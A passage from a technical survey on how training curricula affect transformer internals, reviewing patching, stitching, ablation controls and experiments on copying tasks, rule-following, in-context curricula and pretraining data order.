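*Weight Patching* (2026) defines a version of patching that uses two models and a single input, copying activations from a specialised model into the base model it came from. The two models' coordinates are usually close enough for this to make sense, but the hybrid can still behave unlike either of them. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved hidden states between base and fine-tuned versions of language models. In one case, the fine-tuned model scored −0.04 on the measure under study, but the base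 model patched with some of the fine-tuned model's states scored −0.48, so the patch overshot the difference it was meant to explain.

Two models trained separately on different curricula generally have different coordinates, so copying hidden vectors between them is not meaningful. Starting both from the same weights may keep their coordinates closer, but doesn't guarantee that they stay aligned.

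Attention patterns are easier to transfer between models because their rows refer to positions in the text rather than to hidden coordinates. A researcher can match the heads, run both models on the same text, and make one model use the other's attention weights with its own values. But each model learned its values together with its own weights. In the earlier example, two heads both output 1, one with weights (0.5, 0.5) and values 2 and 0, the other with weights (0.25, 0.75) and values 4 and 0. If they exchange weights, the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 2, so the swap disrupts both models.

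*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem in image models by training the receiving model. The new model used a pretrained model's attention patterns and learned everything else from scratch. It classified 85.1 per cent of images correctly, compared with 83.0 per cent for a model trained without those patterns and 85.7 per cent for the pretrained model after fine-tuning. The patterns therefore contained much of what made pretraining useful, but the result doesn't show that swapping patterns between two finished models would work.

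Borrowed patterns also don't always help a model that can adapt to them. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 11 families of pretrained models. Patterns from four of the families made the new model up to 5.1 percentage points worse than one trained from scratch. Adding the architectural parts that the new model lacked and the original models had, with random starting values, reversed all four failures. Models that differ only in their curriculum don't have this architectural mismatch, but the result shows that a model can reproduce a pattern without being able to use it.

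A swap between curricula also needs a seed baseline, from models that exchange patterns with another seed of the same curriculum.

### Stitching

Stitching joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. In between, researchers put a simple layer, usually

T(h) = Wh + b

where h is a hidden vector from the first model. They freeze both models and train only W and b. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) presents this as a compromise between plugging one model's vectors directly into the other and fine-tuning all the later layers. If model B's vectors are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, direct plugging-in would fail, but W can learn the rotation.

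Training the stitching layer solves the coordinate problem but also makes success hard to interpret. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that image networks trained on the same data could be stitched almost perfectly. But Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also got high accuracy when they joined a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the stitching layer had found vectors that led to similar results but differed from those the second network normally uses. If the first network has already recognised a dog, for example, the stitching layer only needs to produce some vector that makes the second network answer "dog". *Model Alignment Search* (2025) likewise concludes that successful stitching doesn't necessarily show that two networks do a task in the same way.

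One can instead fit T to reproduce the second model's actual vectors, without using the answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts this direct matching with training T on the task. If T is linear, direct matching is an ordinary least-squares problem. It also avoids the randomness of training T, which the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) identifies as a source of unstable results. Direct matching can still fail because the vectors differ in directions that the second model never uses, so a poor fit does not prove that the models behave differently.

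### Backup components

Other parts of a model can compensate for an ablation and make the removed component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was disabled, another made up for part of its contribution, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which might be expected to encourage such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the paper's estimate that the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 3.0 to the correct logit would lower the logit by only 0.9.

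Comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of ablating it can reveal this compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this comparison for individual heads in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a million tokens of text. Compensation was common in the later layers but incomplete, so removing a head usually still had a small effect.

Researchers can also disable several heads together. In Xu's seed-42 model, disabling the four code-word heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, a total of 36.6. Disabling all four at once lowered it by 69.2 points. Testing the heads only individually would have badly underestimated their importance.

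Some heads lower the correct answer's logit, and ablating them improves performance. Ablating them together with helpful heads can therefore change performance very little, even though ablating either group alone has a considerable effect.

### Unfamiliar internal states

An ablated model may fail because its later layers receive vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Even mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average, can cause this. If a component outputs 3 for one task and −3 for another, its mean is 0, which never occurs in normal use. Patching from a similar real input usually causes less disruption, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, but the mixture of two runs may still be unusual. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method could change the conclusions. It also gives tentative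 evidence that some corruption methods cause abnormal behaviour. A result is more convincing when mean ablation and patching in both directions support it.

### Random controls

An intervention may also have a large effect because it damages the model generally. Researchers can check for this by measuring something that the intervention should leave intact. Bruijns and colleagues checked whether their models still produced grammatical sentences, and Xu measured the loss on ordinary text. Disabling the four code-word heads raised this loss only from 1.71 to 1.82. Disabling all 16 heads in the layer raised it to 3.96, so the model's failure to recall code words after that intervention is only weak evidence that the layer matters for the code-word task in particular.

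Another check is to disable the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In the seed-42 model, this kind of control left accuracy at 85 per cent, which supports the claim that the four heads were special. But one random choice can be misleading. For a test on repeated random tokens, Xu selected the heads with the highest induction scores in three larger models, then disabled matched random sets instead. The table shows the models' accuracy:

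| Model | No ablation | First random set | Mean of eight more sets | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, disabling the first random set of heads made the model almost nine times as accurate. That result alone would suggest that the heads suppress the correct answer, but Xu looked for a mechanism and did not find one. Disabling another set lowered accuracy to 0.65 per cent, which alone would suggest that almost any heads in those layers are essential.

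Xu recommends at least five random sets when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one enough when it is small. But a single set can't show how much the results vary, and a first result close to 4.05 per cent would have hidden the wide range in Pythia 1B. Five sets are also too few for a significance test. If the chosen heads were no different from the others, they would still have the largest effect of all the sets one time in six. Reducing this chance to one in twenty requires 19 random sets. These sets all come from the same trained model, so comparing curricula requires repeating the procedure in every run.

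## Do curricula change attention in small controlled tasks?

Curricula can change both where a small transformer attends and which of its layers a task depends on. The evidence comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know the correct rule, control every training example and can repeat training many times. The experiments did not match loss within a stated tolerance, so how much each one shows about curricula at equal loss depends on its design.

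### Two copying rules

Bruijns and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment, on the two copying tasks. Every sequence consists of four solved examples and a question, all following the same rule:

| Rule | Solved examples | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy first | `rmtca:r` `pwlke:p` `hsdou:h` `nvgbi:n` | `czfaq:` | `c` |
| Copy last | `rmtca:a` `pwlke:e` `hsdou:u` `nvgbi:i` | `czfaq:` | `q` |

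No symbol indicates the rule, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The models had two layers with four heads each and trained for 120 epochs (passes through a fixed set of 20,000 sequences). In the changing-mixture runs, 90 per cent of the sequences followed the copy-last rule for the first 10 epochs. This share then fell steadily to 50 per cent by epoch 90 and stayed there. In the constant-mixture runs, the share was 50 per cent throughout. Both groups spent the last 30 epochs on the same mixture, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from the data used at the end of training.

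All 100 changing-mixture runs learned to answer new questions under both rules, but only 22 of the 100 constant-mixture runs did. (The paper's appendix lists 30 runs per curriculum, with no explanation for the discrepancy.) The other 78 soon reached 50 per cent accuracy and stayed there, splitting their probability between the string's first and last symbols. Their training loss still fell, apparently because they memorised the training sequences.

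But memorising can't be the whole explanation. When Bruijns and colleagues generated new sequences for every epoch, which left nothing to memorise, 19 of 20 runs with a changing mixture learned both rules, compared with none of the 20 runs with a constant mixture.

All five runs also learned both rules with a constant 85:15 mixture, though more slowly. Bruijns and colleagues consider this an implicit curriculum, because the model still learns the more common rule first. Learning the rules one after the other seems to be what helps, whether or not anyone planned the order.

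### Removing the second layer's attention

Before comparing circuits, Bruijns and colleagues excluded every run that scored below 90 per cent on either rule. This left all 100 changing-mixture runs and the 22 successful constant-mixture runs. They then applied mean ablation to the second layer's attention block and measured the accuracy that remained:

| Training mixture | Copy first | Copy last |
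|---|---|---|
| 90:10 moving to 50:50 | 2.06% | 99.1% |
| 50:50 throughout | 51.9% | 42.9% |

The paper concludes that the model developed separate circuits for the two rules when trained on the changing mixture, but handled both rules in the same attention block when trained on the constant mixture.

Without the second layer's attention, the changing-mixture models seem to apply the rule they learned first to every question. A model that always copied the last symbol would score 100 per cent on copy-last questions and about 2 per cent on copy-first questions, because the first and last symbols are the same in one string out of 50. The first row of the table shows almost exactly these scores. If the models do have this default, the second layer's attention would override it in the intact model whenever the examples call for the other rule.

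The constant-mixture models have no such default. They score near 50 per cent on both rules, about what guessing between the two symbols would give. The averages don't show whether each run guesses or whether some runs always copy the first symbol and others the last.

Direct logit attribution gave a similar result. In the changing-mixture models, the second layer's attention contributed mostly to copy-first answers, and that layer's feed-forward block contributed mostly to copy-last answers. In the constant-mixture models, the attention contributed strongly to both kinds of answer.

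### Restoring keys and values

Activation patching showed how the information about the rule reaches the answer. Bruijns and colleagues flipped the answers in the four examples, as in the two rows of the first table, and restored one part of the second layer at a time. These are the average recovery scores in per cent, with standard deviations across runs:

| What they restored | Changing mixture, copy first | Changing mixture, copy last | Constant mixture, copy first | Constant mixture, copy last |
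|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keys | 81.2 ± 20.7 | 39.0 ± 34.4 | 99.8 ± 0.3 | 99.3 ± 0.6 |
| Values | 19.7 ± 22.8 | 19.3 ± 21.6 | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| Keys and values | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Input to the feed-forward block | 54.9 ± 37.1 | 89.3 ± 23.8 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |

Restoring the keys changes only where the heads attend. In the constant-mixture models, this alone recovered nearly every correct answer, so these models apply the rule through their second-layer attention pattern. The heads presumably attend to the first symbol of the question under one rule and to the last symbol under the other.

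The changing-mixture curriculum reliably produced a division between the rules, but the models used several routes, and the balance between them varied from run to run. For copy-last questions, a standard deviation of 34.4 around a mean of 39.0 means that restoring the keys brought back most of the answers in some runs and very few in others.

Restoring the keys and values together recovered every copy-last answer, even though removing the whole attention block had hardly affected that rule. Bruijns and colleagues explain that the attention block is sufficient for copy-last but not necessary. The first layer's attention has already added the answer to the residual stream, where the second feed-forward block can use it. The feed-forward block's 54.9 per cent recovery on copy-first is harder to interpret. The block's input also contains what the second layer's attention has just added, so the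 recovery doesn't show that the information bypassed attention.

The hidden representations differed too. A linear probe at the final colon could reliably tell which rule applied in the changing-mixture models, but not in the constant-mixture models. After the last feed-forward block, the vectors for the two rules had a cosine similarity near 0 in the changing-mixture models and near 1 in the constant-mixture models. The constant-mixture models also answered correctly, so they must have identified the rule. If the rule acts through the keys of earlier positions, the final position may receive only the symbol to copy, without a separate signal for the rule.

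### Refusals that spread

Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to refuse questions under one rule and keep answering under the other. They trained the models on 20,000 new sequences, using each three times. In 90 per cent of the sequences, the correct answer was a special refusal symbol. The remaining 10 per cent followed the other rule, with its usual answers.

Both groups learned to refuse the intended questions. The changing-mixture models rarely refused other questions, and their accuracy on those hardly fell. The constant-mixture models wrongly refused many other questions early in fine-tuning, but their accuracy on them later recovered. The curriculum therefore affected how selectively the models learned to refuse more than whether they eventually learned to refuse.

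Patching the fine-tuned models linked the refusals to the earlier circuits. In the constant-mixture models, inserting keys from a question the model had learned to refuse was enough to cause a refusal, whichever rule the question concerned. In the changing-mixture models, keys, values and the feed-forward block all contributed to refusals. Fine-tuning apparently built on the components that already handled the rules, which made it hard to change one rule without the other in models that used a shared route for both.

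If so, models with more specialised components should make fewer mistaken refusals. Bruijns and colleagues tested this across a wide range of learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. They measured specialisation by how differently removing each component affected the two rules, and compared it with the highest rate of wrong refusals during fine-tuning. The correlation was −0.70 for two-layer models (about 49 per cent of the variance) and −0.21 for four-layer models (about 4 per cent).

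The calculation pools runs from all the curricula, so part of the correlation may only reflect the difference between them. The few constant-mixture runs that developed specialised components anyway are more informative. They also made fewer wrong refusals, which suggests that the circuit matters more than the schedule that produced it, at least in two-layer models.

### How well matched were the copying models?

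The two groups were close in accuracy. In the patching experiment, the intact changing-mixture models answered 99.6 per cent of copy-first and 98.4 per cent of copy-last questions correctly, compared with 99.6 and 99.2 per cent for the constant-mixture models. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal loss. Two models could both be 100 per cent accurate and have losses of 0.01 and 0.51 nats, if one gave every correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the other gave it 0.60. Bruijns and colleagues selected runs by accuracy and did not test whether their losses on new questions were equivalent.

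The selection is a bigger problem, because it kept every changing-mixture run but only the most successful 22 per cent of the constant-mixture runs. If certain starting values favour a circuit in the second layer's attention, and constant-mixture runs can succeed only with those values, the selected constant-mixture runs would share that circuit because of their starting values. The curriculum would then seem to have changed the circuit directly, when it had only allowed runs with other starting values to succeed.

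One way to check this would be to train a changing-mixture model from the starting values of each of the 22 survivors, then compare the two models in each pair. Another would be to use settings in which constant-mixture runs consistently succeed, which would avoid discarding most of one group. Bruijns and colleagues found such settings in their wider search, but they were rare.

### Rules about people

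In the second experiment, which did not require selecting runs, Bruijns and colleagues trained four-layer models on short descriptions of people, such as "This person is named Alice, lives in Paris, speaks French". Five rules connected the features. For example, anyone named Alice had to be a builder, and anyone who played tennis had to live in Sydney. Some training sentences followed the rules, some broke them, and some didn't trigger any.

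In one group of 20 runs, the share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5 to 80 per cent over 800 epochs. In the other 20 runs, it stayed at 40 per cent. The average share was the same in both groups. All the models then trained for another 200 epochs without any rule-breaking sentences.

After this fine-tuning, the two groups looked the same when they wrote sentences freely, and almost none of the sentences broke a rule. But the rising-share models gave significantly less probability to rule-breaking words on targeted prompts, each of which triggered one rule and stopped just before the word that the rule determined, as in "This person is named Alice and works as a". Free writing is the easier test because a sentence that doesn't trigger any rule counts as following the rules.

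The groups also differed in attention. Bruijns and colleagues measured the attention weight from the last token of a prompt to the condition token, the word that triggers the rule ("Alice" in the example). In the first layer, this weight was significantly higher in the rising-share models, and it had appeared earlier in their training.

To test whether this attention mattered, the researchers set the weight on the condition token to zero and rescaled the rest of the row. Doing this in the first layer made both groups break the rules more often, and the effect was larger in the rising-share models. Part of that difference is expected, because the rising-share models had more weight to remove. Both groups still produced grammatical sentences.

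They also took the first attention block's output from a prompt that triggered a rule and inserted it into a prompt that didn't. This made the models more likely to complete the second prompt with the word the rule required in the first, and the effect was again stronger in the rising-share group. The groups therefore differed in what attention contributed to the answer as well as in their attention weights.

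The data at the end of pretraining are a possible confounder, because by then 80 per cent of the sentences broke the rules in the rising-share group and 40 per cent did in the other. But a simple recency effect should have made the rising-share models worse at following the rules, and they were better.

Results from three more curricula also suggest that early data affects how models behave after fine-tuning. Models whose training data went from 80 to 5 per cent rule-breaking sentences did as badly on targeted prompts after fine-tuning as models with a constant 80 per cent. Models whose share rose did about as well as models with a constant 5 per cent. Just before fine-tuning, the falling-share models had broken the rules less often than the rising-share models, so fine-tuning reversed the order.

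Bruijns and colleagues suggest that the first layer is especially sensitive to early data because it settles first. Under both main curricula, its query, key and value weights approached their final values sooner than those of later layers. If most sentences follow the rules while the first layer is settling, it can learn to attend to the words that trigger them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by freezing the first layer partway through training.

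The two main groups had similar loss curves during fine-tuning, so they were better matched than the groups in the other experiment. Similar curves don't establish that the losses were equal, though, and a small average difference could be concentrated on the words that the rules determine. The analysis included every run, and 20 runs per group are more than enough for a permutation test.

### A curriculum inside each sequence

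Lee and colleagues studied in-context curricula, in which each training sequence leads from the simple functions aˣ and bˣ to their combination, b to the power aˣ. For example, if a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2, then aˣ is 9, and the model has to find 5⁹ modulo 7 (the remainder after dividing 5⁹ by 7). The powers of 5 repeat every six steps modulo 7, so 5⁹ has the same remainder as 5³ = 125, and the answer is 6.

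The model can't get this answer by copying a result from the first part of the sequence. There, the result for x = 2 is the remainder of 9 after division by 7, which is 2, but the combination needs the remainder after division by 6, which is 3. The simple examples are useful because they reveal a and b.

Each sequence had 24 examples. A 10-10-4 curriculum, for instance, had ten for each simple function and four for the combination. The models had eight layers with eight heads each, and the tests used pairs of a and b that had not occurred together in training. The curriculum models made few errors even on the first combined example, where a comparison model could only guess. The comparison models improved with more examples, but their error rate levelled off above that of the curriculum models.

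Probing showed that the curriculum models represented the necessary intermediate values, aˣ modulo 58 and b, while processing the combined examples. The probes were most accurate in layers 5 and 6, before the model produced its answer. These values were much harder to read in the comparison models. Probes with shuffled labels scored close to zero, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

Lee and colleagues also tested the models without probes, by giving them simple examples for one pair of a and b alongside combined examples for a different pair. The 10-10-4 and 8-8-8 models failed this mismatch test and did not improve as they saw more combined examples. These models evidently relied on the simple functions, even when those functions were misleading.

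A 4-4-16 model, which had 16 combined examples, improved slightly after the first one. Probes found the intermediate values much more at the first combined example than at later ones. The model seems to have used the simple functions when it had no earlier combined examples to learn from, then learned directly from the combined examples. During training, it learned to solve later combined examples before it learned the simple functions, while the 10-10-4 model learned the simple functions first. The length of each part of the curriculum therefore affected both the order of learning and the final method.

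Two attention heads in layer 6 of the 8-8-8 model fit this account, connecting the combined examples with the earlier blocks of simple ones. The comparison model's patterns showed no such blocks, but its sequences contained only one function each, so there were no separate blocks to attend to. The different inputs could therefore explain the different patterns. Running both models on the same sequences would be a fairer test, although the comparison model would then face a kind of sequence it had never seen in training.

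Other features of the study also limit what it shows about attention:

- Lee and colleagues displayed selected heads and did not report how many of the others behaved in the same way.
- They used only two data seeds, too few for a useful permutation test.
- The comparison models trained on 300 million sequences and the curriculum models on 200 million. The extra training makes it unlikely that the comparison models did worse because they had stopped too early, but it could also have changed their attention.
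- They did not intervene on the heads. They describe their evidence about the mechanism as correlational and recommend path patching as a next step.

The benefit also depended on the modulus. All the curricula reduced errors when the modulus was 37, but only the 11-11-2 version did when it was 41. With fewer than 11 examples of each simple function, the models did not learn those functions, so they could not combine them.

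### Earlier work on polynomial functions

An earlier study, *How does Multi-Task Training Affect Transformer In-Context Capabilities?* (Bhasin, Ossowski and colleagues, 2024), connected curricula with particular attention heads, but its models differed too much in accuracy to isolate an effect on attention. The models were trained to infer linear, quadratic and cubic functions from examples. A sequential curriculum presented the three types one after another, a mixed curriculum kept the earlier types when it added a new one, and a random curriculum included all three from the start.

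"Retrospective heads" attend from each function value to the input that produced it. Masking seven of these heads in a mixed-curriculum model raised its error sharply, while masking seven other heads did not. The same heads were retrospective for linear, quadratic and cubic functions, so the model appeared to reuse them. But the sequential-curriculum model also had the same retrospective heads for all three function types and failed to learn any of the functions, so having such heads was not enough for learning.

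Three of five models trained on a mixed curriculum learned quadratic functions, compared with none of the five trained on quadratic functions alone. The quadratic-only model that Bhasin and colleagues examined had no retrospective heads, but it hadn't learned the task, so this isn't evidence of how a curriculum changes attention in a successful model.

A more recent experiment, in *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), has the same problem. Models had to determine whether three particular positions in an eight-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Under two curricula, attention concentrated on the correct chain of intermediate steps. But the curriculum models were far more accurate than models trained directly on the full problem, and the learning rates differed. The attention patterns may therefore reflect only which models had solved the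 problem.

### How the task determines which heads form

Some attention heads can form only after others, which helps explain why the order of learning matters. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studied a task that requires following a chain of links. For example, if Ann lives in Rome, Ben lives with Ann, and Cal lives with Ben, a model has to go through Ben and Ann to find where Cal lives. The experiment used random vectors instead of names, with four separate chains in every sequence.

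One group of models had to output every item on the way to the answer, and the other only the final item. All 64 models in the second group failed, with mean squared errors above 0.7, even though their chains had only three steps. A model that output the average of the four possible final items would have an error of 0.75. The failed models may therefore have identified the four candidates without learning to choose between them, like the copying models that stayed at 50 per cent.

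With intermediate items as targets, the models always learned the steps in order. Muşat tracked this process in a 24-layer model with one head per layer. After a long period of slow progress, heads in layers 14 and 21 together formed an induction head, which could follow one link. A head in layer 22 then used their output to follow the next link, and heads in layers 23 and 24 came to follow the last two.

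Muşat calls the intermediate targets an implicit curriculum, but they don't change the order of the data, as a curriculum usually does. They also give the model more information about the correct answer, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of learning in steps from the benefit of extra information.

The study also shows that circuits can vary widely under the same curriculum, even when the order of learning is strict. Muşat trained three 12-layer models on the same task, with intermediate targets, and all reached an error below 0.01. In each, the first useful head connected the two items in a pair, but the rest of the circuit differed greatly between models. Each model used four heads, although three would have been enough. Three models are too few to measure a seed baseline.

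In other tasks, the statistics of the data influence how heads divide the work. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and two heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. In ordinary lists, where neighbouring numbers were 4.7 apart on average after sorting, the two heads handled different ranges of numbers.

When the researchers removed lists with wide gaps until the average gap was 2.2, the model learned a different solution. Both heads attended to similar numbers, but one copied numbers from the whole range and the other slightly suppressed them. Removing the suppressing head did not change the model's accuracy and raised its loss only slightly.

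The heads' behavior depended on how much the gaps varied as well as on their average size. Among lists with similar average gaps, very little variation left one head almost completely switched off. More variation produced a suppressing head, and with still more, the heads divided the numbers between them.

Urdshals and Urdshals also found that the order of training matters. When they further trained the model whose heads had split the numbers, this time on lists with small gaps, one of its heads became a suppressing head. But when they further trained the model with a suppressing head on ordinary lists, its heads did not split the numbers. So a model that sees small gaps first can end up with different heads from one that sees only ordinary lists, even if both finish on the same data.

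They suggest two reasons for this asymmetry. The solution with a suppressing head has a lower local learning coefficient, so training may have difficulty moving away from it. Also, one head can gradually take over the other's numbers, range by range, but there is no equally smooth path back. They checked three seeds for the ordinary lists but did not vary the seed systematically. They also did not establish that the two models had equal loss on ordinary lists after the extra training, as a test at matched loss would require.

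## Do curricula change the internals of language models?

Changing the order of the training data can change what a language model's hidden vectors contain and how they are arranged. It is much less clear whether it changes attention patterns. Among the main experiments, only Fu's study of GPT-2 measured attention patterns, and its design can't separate the effect of the curriculum from other causes. The others measured weights, gradients, hidden vectors or the outputs of attention blocks. Only one of them produced models with nearly equal final losses.

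### The same phases in every order

Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of web pages, scientific papers, program code and other text. They cut the collection into fixed samples of 2,048 tokens. Each run saw the same samples, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores:

- Age of acquisition is the average age at which people learn the words in the sample.
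- Word frequency is the average frequency of the words, on a logarithmic scale.
- Verb variation is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. A sample with 100 verbs, 40 of them different, scores 40/√100 = 4.

All three orders went from low scores to high, so the frequency order began with the samples containing the rarest words. These samples included a lot of program code, which was relatively easy for the models to predict, so putting them first was consistent with an easy-to-hard curriculum despite the rare words. Across model sizes, the average correlation between a sample's score and its loss was 0.62 for age of acquisition, 0.73 for frequency and 0.76 for verb variation.

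To find out whether the orders led through different stages of learning, Elgaar and Amiri described every checkpoint by 14 numbers calculated from the weights, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these numbers. This kind of model assumes that each checkpoint is in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical values of the 14 numbers, and that training moves between states with certain probabilities. They fitted one such model to the 14-million-parameter runs of all four orders, so that a state meant the same thing in each. Five states scored best on two standard criteria for choosing the number of states.

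Models trained on all four orders went through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in them. The frequency runs stayed longer in one phase, while the runs sorted by age of acquisition or verb variation stayed longer in another before entering the last. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that the curricula changed how long each phase lasted and which data the model saw during it, but did not create new phases.

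This doesn't show that the models developed the same attention heads, because the 14 numbers summarize all the weights and contain no information about where any head attends. For example, if the entries of all of a head's keys were shuffled in the same way and its queries were left alone, their dot products would change, and so would the attention pattern. The sizes and singular values of the weight matrices would stay the same.

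Some of the measurements, such as the norms of the weight matrices, can also grow with training time whatever the order of the training data, as Merrill and colleagues found for T5. This growth may partly explain the shared phases.

Language models may also learn skills in a common order. The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis (2026) reports a stable order across models. But models that learn skills in the same order can still have different internals. Muşat's three 12-layer models all learned the steps of a task in the same order and ended with very different circuits.

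In simpler languages, models may learn all the parts at the same time. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small transformers on context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that build strings out of nested parts. A subgrammar is a self-contained group of these rules that produces one kind of part, such as the arithmetic expressions in a programming language. Without a curriculum, the models improved on all the subgrammars in parallel instead of mastering the simple ones first.

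Schulz and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence between a grammar and a model is a sum over its subgrammars. For a grammar made up of two subgrammars, A and B,

KL(P‖Q) = KL(P‖Q)_A + KL(P‖Q)_B

where P is the grammar's distribution over strings, Q is the model's, and each term on the right averages over the contexts in which the subgrammar occurs. As with losses on different sources of text, the terms can differ between models with the same total. If a curriculum starts with subgrammar A, researchers should therefore compare the two terms separately.

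### Gradient noise and output saturation

Elgaar and Amiri found larger differences when they looked at the stability of training. Each training step uses the gradient from a small batch, which differs from the average gradient over all the data. The gradient noise scale compares the two:

B = tr(Σ)/‖G‖²

G is the average gradient, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the individual gradients around it. Suppose a model has two parameters, an average gradient of (3, 4), and gradient variances of 20 and 30. Its noise scale is then 50/25 = 2. If the average gradient shrinks to (0.3, 0.4) and the variances stay the same, the noise scale rises to 50/0.25 = 200.

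In models of 14 million to 70 million parameters, random order tended to give a higher gradient noise scale than the curricula, especially late in training. The differences were smaller and less consistent at 160 million and 410 million. Sorting may lower the noise scale without changing the model. Neighbouring samples in a sorted order resemble each other, so their gradients will vary less if they are computed on the run's current data.

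The other measure concerns the output matrix, which turns the last hidden vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model, this vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, which limits the sets of next-token probabilities the model can produce. Late in training, a few directions can come to dominate the output matrix of such a model, which is called saturation.

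To measure it, Elgaar and Amiri divide each of the matrix's r singular values by their total, which gives shares p₁ to pᵣ, and calculate

H = Σ pᵢ log(r·pᵢ)

Four equal singular values give H = 0. If the largest has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, H is 0.446. The name "singular entropy" is confusing because this measure rises as the values become more concentrated, unlike the entropy of an attention row.

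In models of up to 160 million parameters, singular entropy rose sharply near the end of the random-order runs but not under the three curricula. At 410 million parameters, the orders hardly differed. Elgaar and Amiri also trained one-billion-parameter models in random order and by verb variation, and the differences were again smaller than in the small models.

The small models did not end training with the same loss. In the random-order models, loss first improved and then got worse at about the time that singular entropy rose. Elgaar and Amiri plot the loss curves but don't list the final values, so the exact gaps are unclear. The higher singular entropy could be part of a general decline in the random-order models that the curricula avoided or delayed. The orders still looked similar after 10 to 60 billion tokens, so checkpoints from that period may be better for comparing models at matched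 loss.

A reversed run at 31 million parameters started with the highest verb variation instead of the lowest. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was below the forward order's for most of training, and it didn't have the forward order's late advantage. Its singular entropy rose earlier and further than in the forward order but ended well below the level in random order. Sorting in either direction therefore seems to reduce saturation, while the direction matters for accuracy. Reversing the order also reverses the sequence of subjects, so the experiment doesn't show that starting with easier text is what helps.

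### What the hidden vectors contain

The best random baseline comes from a study of Italian, *On the impact of pretraining data ordering* (Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with about 65 million parameters on ten million sentences from Wikipedia. Some models were encoders like BERT, which fill in masked words, and others were decoders like GPT-2, which predict the next token. The researchers sorted the sentences by length, by Gulpease (a readability formula based on sentence and word length) and by Read-IT (a readability system that also takes vocabulary and grammar into account). They also reversed each order.

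For each order, they trained three encoders and three decoders with different starting values. The baseline for each type of model was 30 models trained on five random orders and their reversals, with three sets of starting values for each. The data differed slightly between orders because the two readability orders left out the roughly 4 per cent of sentences that had no valid score.

Dini and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to predict 60 properties of a sentence, such as its length or the share of pronouns. They counted a curriculum as supporting a property only if all three of its models scored at least two standard deviations above the random-order average. By the end of training, the supported properties were mostly those the curriculum had sorted by. Both Gulpease orders raised the probe's rank correlation for average word length by about 0.1, in encoders and decoders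 alike. Sorting by length made sentence length easier for the probes to predict. For most other properties, the curricula did about as well as random order or slightly worse, typically by 0.01 to 0.02.

Starting with easy sentences can't explain the effect on word length, because the reversed order produced it too. Grouping similar sentences is a more likely cause.

The three models trained on each curriculum saw the data in the same order. If each order counts as one observation, comparing one sorted order with ten random ones can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. But the same property stood out in both directions and both types of model, so chance probably doesn't explain it.

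Some early gains came from processing more tokens. Every training step used 256 sentences, whatever their length, so by the tenth checkpoint, encoders that started with the longest sentences had processed 60.0 million tokens, while those that started with the shortest had processed 8.7 million. The first group seemed to learn some properties faster, but that advantage disappeared when Dini and colleagues compared the models after the same number of tokens. Comparing attention patterns at equal training steps would also confuse the effect of sentence order with the effect of more data.

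The curricula also changed how the vectors were spread out. In encoders, sorting by length or Gulpease, whether forward or reversed, concentrated the vectors along fewer directions than random order did. In decoders, the differences in spread were smaller by the end of training, and the number of directions needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance was about the same for all orders. The vectors' local structure, estimated from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours, barely differed between orders in either type of model.

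Not all of these models had comparable losses. Perplexity stayed only slightly above the random baseline with the Read-IT orders, but with the Gulpease orders it rose sharply whenever training returned to the beginning of the sorted data. Sorting by length had a similar effect, especially in encoders. The Read-IT encoders were closest to the baseline in both perplexity and the spread of their vectors. The other orders may therefore have affected the vectors partly because training ended less successfully.

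Dini and colleagues also ranked held-out sentences by how poorly each model predicted them. Any two random orders produced nearly the same ranking. In decoders, the forward curricula also produced rankings close to those from random order, with correlations above 0.93, and only the reversed orders produced noticeably different ones. Most of the curricula changed the rankings more in encoders. Data order can therefore affect which sentences a model predicts well, in addition to its average performance.

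### Different skills at nearly equal loss

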